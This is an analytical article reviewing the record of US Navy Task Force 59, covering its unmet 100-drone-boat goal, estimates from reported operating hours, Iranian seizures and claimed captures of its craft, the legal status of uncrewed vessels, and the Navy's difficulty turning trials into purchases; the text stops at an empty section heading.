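# Assessments and criticisms of US Navy Task Force 59's record

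## What was Task Force 59 set up to do, and did it reach 100 vessels?

Task Force 59 is a US Navy unit in Bahrain that brings unmanned craft and artificial intelligence into naval operations around the Arabian Peninsula. It belongs to the Fifth Fleet, the US naval command for the Gulf, the Red Sea and nearby waters. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then the fleet's commander, established the unit on 9 September 2021. He said its two aims were to "enhance our maritime domain awareness" and "increase deterrence" (Franklin, 2021, *U.S. 5th Fleet Launches New Task Force to Integrate Unmanned Systems*). Maritime domain awareness means knowing which ships are where and what they are doing. Deterrence here meant that smugglers and Iranian forces would hold back if they expected to be seen. The unit's boats have since become involved in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. In June, one of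 them picked up two Army aviators near the Strait of Hormuz, according to Nextgov's *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (2026).

The argument for unmanned surveillance began with the size of the Fifth Fleet's area, which covers about 2.5 million square miles of water and 21 countries. In Marine Technology News' *Navy Establishing Unmanned Surface Vessel Fleet for Persistent ISR in Middle East* (2022), Cooper put the distance from the Suez Canal around the Arabian Peninsula to the northern end of the Gulf at 5,000 miles and called this "perhaps too large an area to cover with manned vessels". His staff had sketched the idea in a two-page white paper. They left long research projects to other parts of the Navy and looked for craft already on the market, which the Navy then mostly leased.

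Three unmanned surface vessels (USVs), boats with no crew aboard, stand out in the task force's early record. The 23-foot Saildrone Explorer uses wind to move and solar power to run its cameras and radar, so it can stay at sea for months. The MANTAS T-12, a small motor boat, sailed beside a Bahraini fast-attack craft in October 2021 during the task force's first exercise at sea. MARTAC, the American company that makes the T-12, also makes the Devil Ray T-38, a fast boat for reaching suspicious ships. Cooper planned for Saildrones to keep watch and for Devil Rays to speed to whatever they found.

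The boats served only as sensors in a larger system, which General Erik Kurilla, then head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), the joint command above the Fifth Fleet, explained to an audience in Bahrain. Kurilla (2022), in *US Central Command Commander General Erik Kurilla remarks*, used the example of a dhow, a traditional trading boat, carrying hidden explosives across the Gulf. Surface drones, buoys and undersea sensors pool their data over a shared network. Software identifies from those data the usual routes and the kinds of vessel that use them, and it flags the dhow when it takes a course unusual for cargo boats. The nearest drone collects more data without waiting for an order, and a team of 14 people ashore reviews the result and decides what to do. In Kurilla's example, two fast drones surround the dhow and a crewed patrol craft arrives within half an hour.

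The dhow was an illustration, but Kurilla told his audience that the technology already existed. Cooper had made a similar claim the month before. He told reporters that about 8,000 ships are under way in the Gulf on a given day, and that no person could pick out the one behaving oddly but the software could. He called the software "pretty accurate". Captain Colin Corridan, the task force's second commander, was more cautious a year later. In an interview for Nextgov's *Navy’s 2-year-old robot task force eyes more AI*, from October 2023, he said his staff were still working towards software that would identify items of concern and raise an alert. Some detection clearly worked in exercises before then, but it is hard to tell from these accounts how much of it ran day to day.

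### The goal of 100 vessels

Cooper announced the fleet at a defence exhibition in Abu Dhabi on 21 February 2022. *US Eyes 100-strong Mideast Sea Drone Fleet* (Cornwell, 2022), a Reuters report, quoted his promise that by the summer of 2023 "100 advanced unmanned surface vessels would be patrolling the waters around this region". The U.S. Navy (2022) used the same terms in its caption to a photograph of the speech. However, *US Navy plans launch of Mideast drone force alongside allies* (2022), an Associated Press report published in Israel Hayom, described 100 drones "both sailing and submersible". The initial accounts therefore differed on whether unmanned underwater vehicles would count towards the 100.

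A month later, on 28 March, Cooper repeated the target to the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank: 100 USVs on patrol by summer 2023. He added that the fleet would "mostly be an investment by partners" (Burgess, 2022, *NAVCENT Commander*). After a briefing on 12 October 2022, Military Times reported that the United States would supply 20 of the boats, leased from industry, and regional partners would supply the other 80. Cooper expected to have the 20 US boats by November but declined to say how many were in the water that day.

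Four-fifths of the target therefore depended on other governments' budgets, and those governments had committed to very little. Bahrain and Kuwait had said they would contribute. In Defense One's *U.S.-Led Drone Fleet Starting To Come Together in Middle East* (2022), Cooper answered "We'll see" when asked how many boats each would bring, and his spokesman would not discuss the state of their decisions. At another event on the same day, Cooper spoke of crewed ships "supplemented by 100, or 50, or you pick the number". That is an odd way for a commander to talk about a public target with a deadline, and it suggests that he cared more about the idea of a large shared fleet than about the figure. That position would be defensible if the Fifth Fleet had not kept reporting progress against the figure.

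On 19 November 2022, Kurilla, the senior commander, changed the goal again. In a speech, he promised a fleet of "over 100 unmanned surface and subsurface vessels" by "this time next year", with at least 80 percent from partners. This added underwater craft to the count and moved the deadline from summer to November 2023. At the next Abu Dhabi exhibition, in February 2023, Cooper was still speaking of surface vessels and "the end of the summer". *What NAVCENT’s Task Force 59 needs to be a true success* (Alsaied and Saab, 2023), an outside analysis, gave the plan as over 100 vessels by late 2023, following Kurilla's date.

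Cooper first described progress as a fraction of the goal at that February exhibition, where he said, "We are approaching the halfway point", in remarks printed by Khaleej Times. Two days later NAVCENT, the US naval headquarters in Bahrain that Cooper also led, said in its official statement, *U.S., Bahrain Establish Working Group to Operationalize Unmanned Fleet* (2023), that "participating nations" were nearing halfway, but gave no total or breakdown by country. Nearly eight months later, in October 2023, the Fifth Fleet's spokesman, Commander Rick Chernitzer, told a Bahraini newspaper, in comments carried by Zawya, "We're about halfway there". He expected the fleet to exceed its goal as partners acquired their own craft.

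By the Navy's own account, the fleet was still only about half its target size when Chernitzer spoke, after the original deadline of summer 2023 had passed. That fraction had hardly changed since February. To meet Kurilla's later deadline, the fleet would have had to double in about a month.

It is less clear which vessels "halfway" counted. The American share was 20, and Defense One's *As a Groundbreaking Unmanned Task Force Hits Stride* (2023) reported in January that the United States had provided all of them. Partners must then have accounted for roughly 30 of the 50. Some of those may well have come from existing stocks, since Israel and the United Arab Emirates both build unmanned craft, and Cooper had said from the start that allies with such craft would operate much of the fleet. But few partner boats appeared in the exercises of the period. When the Emirati navy and Task Force 59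 trained together for a week in February 2023, they fielded five USVs between them, according to NAVCENT's *U.S., UAE Naval Forces Complete First-Ever Bilateral Unmanned Exercise* (2023). NAVCENT's *Bahrain Leads Unmanned Exercise for Multinational Task Force* describes a drill in the Gulf the previous October in which the unmanned boats were three US Navy Saildrones, and Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and Britain brought crewed ships.

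The Fifth Fleet may have counted promised boats as well as actual ones. It is unlikely to have counted every craft that partners had shown at an exercise. Ten nations had brought more than 80 unmanned systems, including aircraft, to a large exercise in early 2022, so by that count the fleet would already have been most of the way to 100 when Cooper announced the goal. The Fifth Fleet did not publicly explain its method, and it is unclear how many boats Bahrain and Kuwait later bought, if any.

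The 100-vessel goal does not appear in the official record after October 2023. NAVCENT's *Task Force 59 Launches New Unmanned Task Group 59.1* (2024), from January of that year, credits the unit with testing and operating more than 23 different unmanned systems, but this figure counts types of system rather than boats. NAVCENT's *Task Force 59 Holds Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) lists technical firsts and the 94 flights of a small unmanned aircraft, and it doesn't mention the goal either. The limited accounts of individual deployments suggest small numbers of boats. Seck, in *Inside the Navy task group testing drone boats in the Red Sea*, described the unit launching "a handful" of them from Aqaba, Jordan, in the spring of 2025.

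The war has brought new boats, but no public count shows that the Middle Eastern fleet ever reached 100. ABC7 San Francisco's *What to know about the unmanned drone boat* (2026) names the types in service but gives no total. They include the Corsair, a 24-foot boat from the Texan company Saronic that the task force began using in late March 2026. AGSI's *Emerging Technologies and U.S. Military Power in the Gulf*, a 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank on the Gulf states, reports that Saronic had built its thirtieth Corsair by May, but not how many went to Bahrain. Secrecy may partly explain the missing totals, particularly in wartime, though the U.S. 6th Fleet, which covers Europe and Africa, stated in 2026 that its own robotics task force had 22 USVs.

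### What the operating hours add up to

On 10 January 2023 Cooper declared that Task Force 59 had reached full operational capability, the military's term for a unit that has the people and equipment to do its job. DefenseScoop's *Navy’s Task Force 59 reaches full operational capability* reports that he cited 11 bilateral exercises, three major international ones and more than 30,000 hours of operating USVs. The declaration applied only to the unit, not to the multinational fleet, which still had half a year to run. By October officials were citing about 15 types of drone, 55,000 hours, more than 30 exercises and six operational deployments. As the reported hours grew, the announcements stopped giving the number of boats. The Navy did not invent the hours figure to cover for a missing fleet, however, since Cooper had used it in his speeches from the beginning.

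The hours logged give a rough measure of the scale of the effort. The total rose by 25,000 hours between 10 January and early October 2023, a period of about 266 days, or 6,400 hours. Dividing 25,000 by 6,400 gives an average of 3.9 craft in operation at any moment. The same calculation works for the earlier announcements.

| Date of the figure | Total operating hours | Average craft operating since the previous figure | Source |
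|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2022 | more than 7,000 | 1.5 (since September 2021) | Burgess |
| about 3 May 2022 | 10,000 | 3.5 | NAVCENT |
| 5 July 2022 | nearly 15,000 | 3.3 | Marine Technology News |
| 10 January 2023 | more than 30,000 | 3.3 | DefenseScoop |
| early October 2023 | 55,000 | 3.9 | Nextgov |

The May figure comes from NAVCENT's *Fifth Fleet Commander Explains the Role of Unmanned, A.I. in Middle East* (2022), in which Cooper also mentioned two vessels that had each spent more than 100 consecutive days at sea. That fits the averages, since two such vessels would account for more than half of the activity in those weeks.

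From the spring of 2022 to the autumn of 2023, while officials spoke of a fleet growing towards 100, the average number of boats operating at once stayed between three and four. If 50 boats had shared the last 25,000 hours equally, each would have worked for about 21 days out of nearly nine months, or about 52 days if only the 20 American boats had shared them. Neither figure looks like the constant patrol that Cooper had described in Abu Dhabi.

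The estimate could be off because the totals at both ends of each interval are round numbers. If the January total was really 32,000, the last average falls to 3.6. Chernitzer attributed the 55,000 hours to "operating surface drones", but Corridan, using the same total, spoke of some 15 types of drone without limiting them to boats. If the October figure includes aircraft, fewer than four boats were at sea on average. The task force may also have left out hours that partners ran on their own craft, in which case the region held more unmanned boats than the total implies. The average also doesn't show when many craft operated at once. In September 2023 the Fifth Fleet used 12 different unmanned platforms with its crewed ships to track Iranian vessels around the Strait of Hormuz for several days. A Devil Ray on call at the pier is also doing part of its job, but it logs no hours. The average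 of four craft therefore measures use, and the Navy certainly had more available.

Officials sometimes used the figure loosely. In January 2024, NAVCENT credited a single lieutenant with over 60,000 unmanned operating hours at sea. The task force had existed for only about 20,000 hours by then, so the number must combine the hours of many craft.

### Coverage, crewed ships and deterrence

Even an exact count of hours would not show whether the unit achieved its two aims, maritime domain awareness and deterrence. An hour counts the same whether a boat films a weapons smuggler or empty sea. To judge maritime domain awareness, one would want to know how many alerts the network raised, how many of them pointed to real wrongdoing, how many led a crewed ship to stop a vessel, and how many smugglers got past. None of the announcements from 2022 to 2025 gives those figures. Deterrence is even harder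 to judge because success means smuggling runs and attacks that never took place.

The Navy says the network let it see further and use its warships better. Cooper claimed in March 2022 that pairs of linked USVs had already expanded awareness "two or three times", and that more partners could raise the gain to 30 times. By May he put the potential gain at 30 or 40 times. In January 2023 he said that two USVs working with a cruiser or destroyer could form a radar barrier 100 miles wide, according to Naval News' *US Navy Highlights TF 59 Contributions to Fleet’s Unmanned Vision*. Chernitzer said that a coastal state that can see 30 km out to sea doubles its range by stationing one unmanned boat beyond that line, and triples it with a second.

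The geometry is sound, since a radar placed further out covers more distant water, and a destroyer with two outlying sensors does not have to search that water itself. The larger multiples are harder to support, because Cooper never gave the baseline he was multiplying, and the 30 or 40 depended on partner boats that were still to come. Coverage also depends on how many boats are out. If each one covers 30 km in every direction, a generous reading of Chernitzer's example, four boats cover some 4,400 square miles at once, less than 0.2 percent of the Fifth Fleet's area. The Navy could fairly reply that nobody needs to watch the whole area, and that a few boats in a narrow strait are more useful than dozens in the open Arabian Sea. That is a good argument for a small, well-placed force, but it does little to support the claim that the fleet had multiplied what it could see across the region.

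The most plausible part of the Navy's case is that drones free crewed ships for other work. Officials told ABC that the Navy has too few crewed vessels to keep constant watch over the region, and a patrol ship could be elsewhere while a Saildrone watches a shipping lane. The price of the drones strengthens the case, since Cooper estimated that the price of one guided-missile destroyer would buy or lease around 2,000 Saildrones. At that rate, 100 would cost a twentieth as much as a destroyer, so price alone is a poor explanation for why the fleet was not ready on time. No published figures show how many days of patrol the Fifth Fleet's warships were spared, or what they did instead.

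The one favourable outside opinion on deterrence from the period came from Bryan Clark, a naval analyst at the Hudson Institute, who told Nextgov in October 2023 that the drones' constant surveillance had "made a difference" by intimidating traffickers and illegal fishermen. He gave no figures, and he praised the task force more firmly for showing that commercial boats could do useful military surveillance in waters as difficult as the Gulf. Cooper took Iran's hostility as a sign of success, saying in January 2023, some months after Iranian forces had twice tried to take Saildrones, "because Iran does not like it, we love them". But Iran went on seizing merchant ships around the Strait of Hormuz that year, and in July its navy tried to take two tankers, firing on one of them, before US forces intervened.

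## Can its vessels be protected from capture?

Iran went after the drone boats as well as the merchant ships. A Saildrone Explorer is easy to capture because it is small, slow and unarmed, and has nobody aboard to cut a tow line. Farzin Nadimi, a specialist on Iran's armed forces, explained in the Washington Institute's *Iranian Seizures Raise Questions About Unmanned Maritime Operations* that the boat's data go to the manufacturer in Alameda, California, and to the Fifth Fleet in Bahrain. People ashore may therefore see a capture begin, but they can do little through the boat itself. To get it back, the Navy needs a ship or aircraft close enough to arrive in time and a commander willing to confront an Iranian crew over an uncrewed boat.

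### The seizures of 2022

At about 11 p.m. on 29 August 2022, the Fifth Fleet spotted the Shahid Baziar, a support ship of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) Navy, towing a Saildrone Explorer in the Gulf. The IRGC Navy is separate from Iran's regular navy. According to U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's official account, *U.S. Navy Foils Iranian Attempt to Capture Unmanned Vessel in Arabian Gulf* (2022), the patrol ship USS Thunderbolt was nearby and responded at once, and a helicopter took off from Bahrain. About four hours later, the Iranian ship disconnected the tow line and left.

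NAVCENT said only that the boat belonged to the Fifth Fleet. Nadimi said it was Task Force 59's and placed the encounter in the central Gulf, probably near Farsi Island, where the IRGC Navy has long been active. He described the Shahid Baziar as a spy ship rather than an ordinary supply vessel, which makes a chance meeting less likely.

Three days later, at about 2 p.m. on 1 September, the Iranian regular navy's frigate Jamaran lifted two more Saildrones out of the southern Red Sea. Two guided-missile destroyers, USS Nitze and USS Delbert D. Black, went to the scene and each launched a helicopter, according to U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022). They stayed in contact with the frigate until it released the boats at 8 a.m. the next day. According to Nadimi, Iran had at first denied holding the boats.

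The Navy may not have recovered all of its equipment. Nadimi reported that the two boats returned without their all-round cameras and satellite communication gear, which left them "virtually inoperable". He thought Iranian sailors "or others" might have stripped them. The Iranian crew certainly had time to remove a few instruments. NAVCENT's statement, issued on the day of the return, doesn't mention missing parts.

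### The legal status of uncrewed craft

Iran presented the seizures as safety measures. It claimed the first Saildrone had lost its navigation links and "drifted" into a busy shipping lane, and that the Iranian crew released it only after briefing the Americans on safety. On 4 September Major General Abdolrahim Mousavi, the commander of Iran's regular armed forces, condemned the use of unmanned vessels in busy shipping routes and denied that Iran wanted to keep them. The same day Major General Mohammad Bagheri, chairman of the general staff, warned that Iranian ships had orders not to "tolerate" foreign unmanned vessels in their path. A rule about hazards would depend on what a particular boat was doing, so Bagheri's warning sounds more like a policy against the boats.

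The Navy said that the boats were in international waters and that the one in the Gulf was US government property. NAVCENT added that the two in the Red Sea had stayed at least four nautical miles from the nearest traffic lane and had operated in that area for more than 200 consecutive days without incident.

Mark J. Valencia, a scholar at a Chinese institute for South China Sea studies, argued Iran's case in the South China Morning Post article *US-Iran sea drone dispute highlights vast scope for conflict over unmanned vessels*. He said that mariners have a customary duty to remove hazards to navigation, and that in the August incident the Iranians returned the boat once they learned whose it was. He also argued that the location supported Iran, which claims an exclusive economic zone over much of the Gulf. Such a zone can reach 200 nautical miles from shore and gives the coastal state special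 rights over resources and research. Other states must have "due regard" for those rights, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires consent for placing scientific research equipment there. Iran also bans foreign military activity in the zone that conflicts with its interests, and India, Malaysia and Thailand have restrictions of their own. Neither Iran nor the United States is a party to the convention. The United States treats most of it as customary law, but Valencia thought Iran would probably deny that a non-party could claim the convention's benefits.

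The safety argument is the weaker of the two. Nadimi called the claim that the boat was drifting "highly improbable", because a Saildrone had sailed 22,000 km around Antarctica in 2019 through freezing seas and fifty-foot waves. That voyage shows the design is sturdy, but any single boat can still lose its link. The four hours it took to hand the boat over to the navy that owned it are harder to explain if the crew was only clearing a hazard. The economic zone argument is stronger for the seizure in the Gulf, where it depends on the boat's exact position and on how far states may restrict military activity in these zones, which they dispute. It cannot justify the second seizure, which took place in the Red Sea, where Iran has no coast.

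Whether an uncrewed boat has a warship's legal protection is less settled. Warships have sovereign immunity, which means that in peacetime no other state may seize them. The convention defines a warship as a marked ship of a state's armed forces, with a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. The US Navy has revised its commander's handbook so that the officer and crew can perform their roles remotely. Valencia replied that declaring a drone a warship "does not necessarily make it so". He also cited Cynthia Parmley and Raul Pedrozo of the US Naval War College, who hold that a USV meant for hostilities must be designated a warship or be launched from one. He observed that these boats seemed to come from a port in Bahrain.

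That rule doesn't decide the 2022 cases, because the Saildrones were unarmed and were taking photographs. On the high seas, the convention gives the same immunity as warships to any ship that a state owns or operates solely for government, non-commercial service, which would cover leased boats too. The drones' immunity then depends on whether a craft with nobody aboard is a "ship". Pedrozo and his colleague James Kraska argue that a ship need not carry people, and the Navy took the same position in 2022 when it demanded the return of what it called a "U.S. vessel".

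Nadimi expected Iran to find further legal grounds for seizing vessels. When China seized an American underwater drone in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone in 2016, it also cited the safety of shipping. Foreign vessels have a right of passage through a strait if they keep moving through it, and Iran could argue that a slow boat on patrol does not meet that condition.

The war made much of this argument moot. Sovereign immunity doesn't stop an enemy in an armed conflict from attacking or capturing military equipment. American drone boats also no longer stay in international waters, as The Maritime Executive reported in September 2026 in *U.S. Central Command Reveals Drone-Boat Presence Inside Iranian Waters*.

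### Losses and claims in 2026

Iran claimed four times in September 2026 to have struck or captured American sea drones, and one of these claims has independent confirmation. On 6 September it said it had struck an uncrewed vessel trying to enter the Strait of Hormuz. The US military called this a "total lie", according to the Associated Press' *Iran claims a strike on a US ship* (2026).

Two days later, the IRGC released pictures of a Dive-LD, a 19-foot unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV) made by the American company Anduril, coming out of the water largely intact. The IRGC's navy said it had "trapped" the vehicle at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. The Pentagon responded that an underwater drone had "malfunctioned more than a day ago" while surveying regional waters (Ali and Brock, 2026, *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*, Reuters). Anduril confirmed the loss.

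Both accounts could be partly true, since Iranian sailors may have found a vehicle that had already broken down. If so, the IRGC exaggerated when it called the recovery a "complex intelligence and operational action". The first American statement was also less than frank, because it did not say that Iran had the vehicle. It called the drone "an older model", although the Navy had received its first Dive-LD only 17 months earlier. TWZ's *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy’s Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured* drew the more worrying inference that American forces had probably lost track of the vehicle, since they would otherwise have destroyed it before Iran could lift it out. The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* linked the model to several specialised Navy units, but neither publication named Task Force 59 as the operator.

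On 10 September the IRGC said that it had hit a Saildrone Explorer at the entrance to the strait. Naval Today's *US Navy's USV hit in Strait of Hormuz, Iran reports* (2026) gave the claimed hull number as 5838. An Iranian video purported to show the boat on fire. Barrett's *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV* (2026) quoted a US official who rejected the claim, telling Military Times that "all of our Saildrones are accounted for and fully operational". The Navy could have strengthened its denial by showing boat 5838 afloat. According to Xinhua's *Iran's IRGC says hit U.S. sea drone in Hormuz Strait* (2026), the IRGC said that Task Force 59 had used Saildrones earlier and that a unit in Khasab, Oman, now ran them, so it did not describe the target as a current Task Force 59 boat.

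The most serious incident came a few days later. Captain Tim Hawkins, CENTCOM's spokesman, said on 15 September that small Iranian boats had tried to take a Saildrone and failed "after CENTCOM forcefully responded". US forces opened fire and destroyed two boats, according to the Associated Press report *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats* (Toropin, 2026). Hawkins added that all of the command's surface drones "remain fully accounted for", repeating the denial of the 10 September claim.

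Ahmad Nafisi, a deputy governor of Iran's Hormozgan province, said that a drone attack on the night of 14 September had hit two fishing boats near Larak Island and left a number of fishermen missing, according to Xinhua's *2 fishing boats targeted in drone attack off Iran's southern coast* (2026). The number of boats and the timing suggest that the two sides were describing the same event, though neither account establishes it. Fishermen might have tried to salvage a strange boat for themselves, or Iranian forces might have used fishing boats to retrieve it. Hawkins's statement called the boats only "Iranian small boats".

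On 27 September Iran claimed to have captured another underwater vehicle. Press TV's *IRGC captures second US underwater drone in Strait of Hormuz* (2026), from Iranian state media, identified it as a Remus 600 and credited a joint intelligence and electronic warfare operation. The US military denied this claim too and called it "clearly desperate", according to Webindia123's *Clearly desperate* (2026), which cited Al Jazeera.

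The IRGC's latest claim concerns a Corsair, the motor boat that Task Force 59 has used since March. On 5 December the IRGC Navy announced it had seized an American unmanned vessel overnight. Its first announcement gave no location, according to Al Bayan's *رويترز* (2026), an Arabic version of a Reuters report, but Press TV's *IRGC Navy says trapped and captured US sea drone* (2026) placed the capture in the Strait of Hormuz. Later that day the IRGC said it had disrupted the Corsair's satellite and radio links with its command centre and then directed it to the Iranian coast. Haqqin.az's *КСИР захватил морской дрон американцев* (2026), a Russian-language report from Azerbaijan, carried that account but did not name the unit that operated the boat.

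No US response to the Corsair claim was known by 6 December. The US military had answered each of the September claims within about a day, so a longer silence would be notable, but one day without a response proves little. The IRGC also said that the boat had helped search for the pilot of a crashed F-16, but the well-known Corsair rescue in June was of a helicopter crew. The IRGC may have meant a different search.

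The claimed method of capture matters more than the boat's history. A Corsair is much faster than a Saildrone, so if Iran did take one by interfering with its links, speed does not guarantee protection. But cutting those links would leave the boat running on its own software. To bring it ashore, Iran would also have had to deceive its navigation, take over its controls or tow it. Footage of an intact hull could show that Iran has a Corsair, but not which of these methods Iran used or whether the boat had broken down first, as the Americans said the Dive-LD had.

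### Can the Navy afford to lose them?

The usual American reply is that such craft are attritable, meaning cheap enough that their owner accepts losing them. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, called the Dive-LD a "mass-produced attritable submarine" and its capture "an expected possibility", in a post quoted in *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV*, Binnie's report for the defence publisher Janes. He said it had already served American forces for thousands of hours. Ali and Brock cite a 2024 report that put the unit price at about $2.5 million, so even 2,000 hours of service would bring the purchase cost down to about $1,250 an hour. This calculation relies on the company's own figure for hours and leaves out the cost of the people and ships that support the vehicle, but a drone that does months of dangerous work before it is lost may well have been worth buying.

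The surface boats are probably cheaper. In Press TV's *‘Intelligence superiority’* (2026), the IRGC valued the Corsair at more than $1.5 million, but as the captor it has an interest in a high figure. The only evidence for the Saildrone Explorer's price is Cooper's comparison with the price of a destroyer, which implies about $1 million each if a destroyer costs roughly $2 billion.

Losing boats creates a supply problem as well as a financial one. At one loss a week, the American share of 20 boats would be gone in five months, so attritable craft need a factory that can replace them. Anduril announced in 2024 that a new plant would raise its capacity from 12 Dive-LDs a year to 200, which makes Luckey's argument more credible for a large buyer than for a small task force leasing a few boats. CENTCOM does accept some losses of surface craft. Barrett (2026), in *Sea drones strike Iranian port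 in combat first for US*, reported that it used three Corsairs in a July strike on an Iranian port. But a boat used up in an attack leaves the enemy less to study than one captured whole.

The Navy says captured vessels offer little to study. In 2022 it described the Saildrone's equipment as commercially available and said the boat stored no sensitive information, and Hawkins made a similar point about the Dive-LD in 2026. This is plausible for cameras and radars that anyone can buy, but less convincing for a whole working system. TWZ argued that Iran would learn about the capabilities and limits of a vehicle in current American service from an intact Dive-LD, which it could then pass to Russia or China. Nadimi, quoted in Barrett's September report, thought the vehicle could help the IRGC improve its own designs. The assurance about data is also hard to check. The Dive-LD was surveying waters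 "in support of ongoing operations" during a war in which Iran had mined the strait, and an enemy might learn even from unclassified survey data which routes the Americans cared about.

The US military has not treated the Saildrones as expendable. In 2022 it sent a patrol ship and a helicopter to recover one boat, then two destroyers and two helicopters to recover a pair. The second incident, a standoff in the Red Sea, took up 36 destroyer-hours, excluding travel to the scene. By then the two Saildrones had each spent over 200 days in the area, a combined total of more than 9,600 hours. If seizures stay that rare, the occasional rescue takes little ship time compared with the hours of surveillance the boats provide.

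Both rescues depended on ships that were already "operating nearby". If the nearest destroyer had been two days away, Jamaran could have kept the boats. A warship that must stay within reach of its drones can still use them to see further, but it cannot leave to meet other needs, which undercuts the claim that drones free crewed ships for other work. The drones do the most to free crewed ships in places where nobody is trying to seize them, which is not the case around Hormuz.

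There is still a reasonable case for defending the boats, because if Iran could seize them without resistance it would probably seize more, and the network would fail however cheap each boat was. Nadimi warned in 2022 that failing to protect the craft would endanger both the concept and American credibility. Aircraft can provide some of that protection without occupying a destroyer, and may have done so in September if the Iranian account of a drone attack near Larak is right. A mechanism to erase data or sink a captured boat would protect its secrets but not keep it in service, and might fail if it needed a command over a link that Iran had cut.

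Nadimi had already raised the possibility, in a Washington Institute analysis, that protecting uncrewed boats more forcefully would put human lives at risk. If the missing fishermen were in the boats that CENTCOM destroyed, several people may have died so that the United States could keep an uncrewed craft worth perhaps a million dollars that, by the US account, had nothing sensitive on board.

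## Did its experiments last?

Task Force 59 obtained most of its early craft through fee-for-service contracts, under which the Navy pays a company for the use of a boat or its data without buying the boat. The company usually supplied the operators too. Michael Stewart, who led the Navy's wider work on unmanned systems, described the routine to reporters in May 2022: "They see it, lease it, get it into the theatre and test it" (Fabey, *Quick-fielding contracting model touted for US Navy Task Force 59 unmanned systems*).

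This approach was fast because the task force did not have to write a formal requirement, win a budget line or wait for a shipyard, which are the slowest steps in buying a vessel. According to Nextgov, it also had far less training and logistics to arrange and kept contracts short enough to drop a craft that no longer suited it.

Under the same terms, the Navy was left with little when a contract ended except what its sailors had learned and any data the contract entitled it to, because the company owned the boat and employed the people who knew how to run it. To keep a type of craft in service for years, the Navy normally needs a program of record, an acquisition program with its own approved requirement and budget line.

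Haase (2025), in *Aligning the Navy's Fleet Experimentation With Capability Development*, argued that contractor-run trials can speed up such programs if the Navy secures the data and agrees on test standards, but warned that a successful demonstration may reveal a need that nobody has budgeted for. One of his examples is the Triton, a solar-powered craft that can submerge. Its maker, Ocean Aero, proved its endurance in exercises that Task Force 59 coordinated, although the government had not bought any Tritons for the purpose. His example of a commercial craft that did lead to a program is the REMUS 300, which its manufacturer is developing into the Navy's Lionfish underwater vehicle. He does not credit Task Force 59 with that program.

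Leasing also limited what the boats could do. Bryan Clark, the Hudson Institute analyst, told Nextgov that the Fifth Fleet had found that the government would probably have to own craft used for military missions. He expected the Pacific Fleet to want drones more for targeting and attack than for surveillance. If he was right, the leasing contracts that worked well in the Gulf were poorly suited to a Pacific war, which worried the Navy most.

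### From trial to purchase

Eric Lipton reported in the New York Times in September 2023 that the team in Bahrain worked on less money than it takes to fuel one of the Navy's big ships, in a year when the shipbuilding budget was $32 billion. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald reprinted his investigation as *Faced with evolving threats, US Navy struggles to change*. Michael Brown, a former director of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that helped set up the trials, asked why the Navy was not fielding the boats "as fast as possible" after some 35,000 hours of testing. Lorin Selby, who had just retired as chief of naval research, had pushed to buy thousands of similar craft. He blamed the budget process, Congress and industry lobbying for stopping him.

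Brown and Selby were defending work they had backed. Captain Alex Campbell, a serving officer whose job was to find cheaper technology, made a complaint that is easier to check when he called the money for it "the dust particle on the pocket lint of the budget". KSL's 2024 report *Sea drone warfare has arrived, but the US is floundering* partly supports him. The Navy had $172 million that year for small and medium underwater drones, falling to $101.8 million in 2025, against a proposed procurement budget of $63 billion. Those figures exclude surface boats, so they show only part of the spending. A Navy spokesperson replied that the service buys according to "fleet demand signals", meaning requests from commanders at sea. That answer fits the Fifth Fleet poorly, since its commander had spent 2022 promoting a fleet of 100 drone boats.

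Carlos Del Toro, then the Navy secretary, told the Times that the service had made "profound progress" in two years and would soon create a Disruptive Capabilities Office. Corridan, the task force's second commander, later became that office's acting director, according to the U.S. Navy. Admiral Michael Gilday, who had just stepped down as the Navy's top officer, had defended a slower pace earlier that year, saying "when we move too fast, we make big mistakes".

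Steven Wills, writing for the Center for Maritime Strategy, a think tank run by the pro-Navy Navy League, identified the mistakes as the Littoral Combat Ship and the Zumwalt-class destroyer, which had failed tests, run late and cost far more than the Navy intended. This had made Congress sceptical, and Wills thought the Navy had to win back its trust with drones that passed their tests at a reasonable price. The comparison with small boats is a little unfair, because the Navy can return a leased boat that fails to its maker. But it is a fair answer to Selby, who wanted thousands. The Navy could not learn from an average of three or four boats at sea, mostly keeping watch, what thousands would do in a war with China.

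In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Navy set criteria for judging when an uncrewed prototype was ready to become an acquisition program. Without such criteria, no one is obliged to act on a good trial. GAO also asked for measures of how the Navy's uncrewed vessels were performing as a group. GAO disagreed with the Navy's response, and in September 2024 it noted that the Navy still had no such measures.

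A later, broader audit, GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), found "limited success" in turning several decades of research into acquisition programs. It is the public version of a classified report from March 2025. The auditors, who interviewed more than 200 officials, blamed turnover among senior leaders and a budget structure in which drones compete with ships, submarines and aircraft carriers. But they thought the Navy's growing number of experiments was helping it work out what to buy. The public version does not name Task Force 59, so it is not a judgment of the unit, but it helps explain why a successful trial in Bahrain might never lead to a purchase.

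The Navy agreed with the recommendations orally but sent no formal letter. Later in 2025 it put its purchases of robotic systems under a single executive, which GAO said might resolve some of the problems. Defense Daily's *GAO Recommends Navy Improve Drone Development Via Reorganization, Iterative Approach* reported that GAO thought the Navy had still not fully carried out the recommendations.

A program of record does not guarantee a usable boat either. GAO criticised the Navy for fixing the requirements of its two largest uncrewed vessels too early. The program for one of them, the Extra Large Unmanned Undersea Vehicle, had cost $885 million over eight years and produced one working prototype, according to SOFX's *U.S. Deploys Uncrewed Drone Boats for Patrols in Iran Conflict, Pentagon Confirms* (2026). Task Force 59 had at least put working craft to sea for much less money.

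### Task Group 59.1

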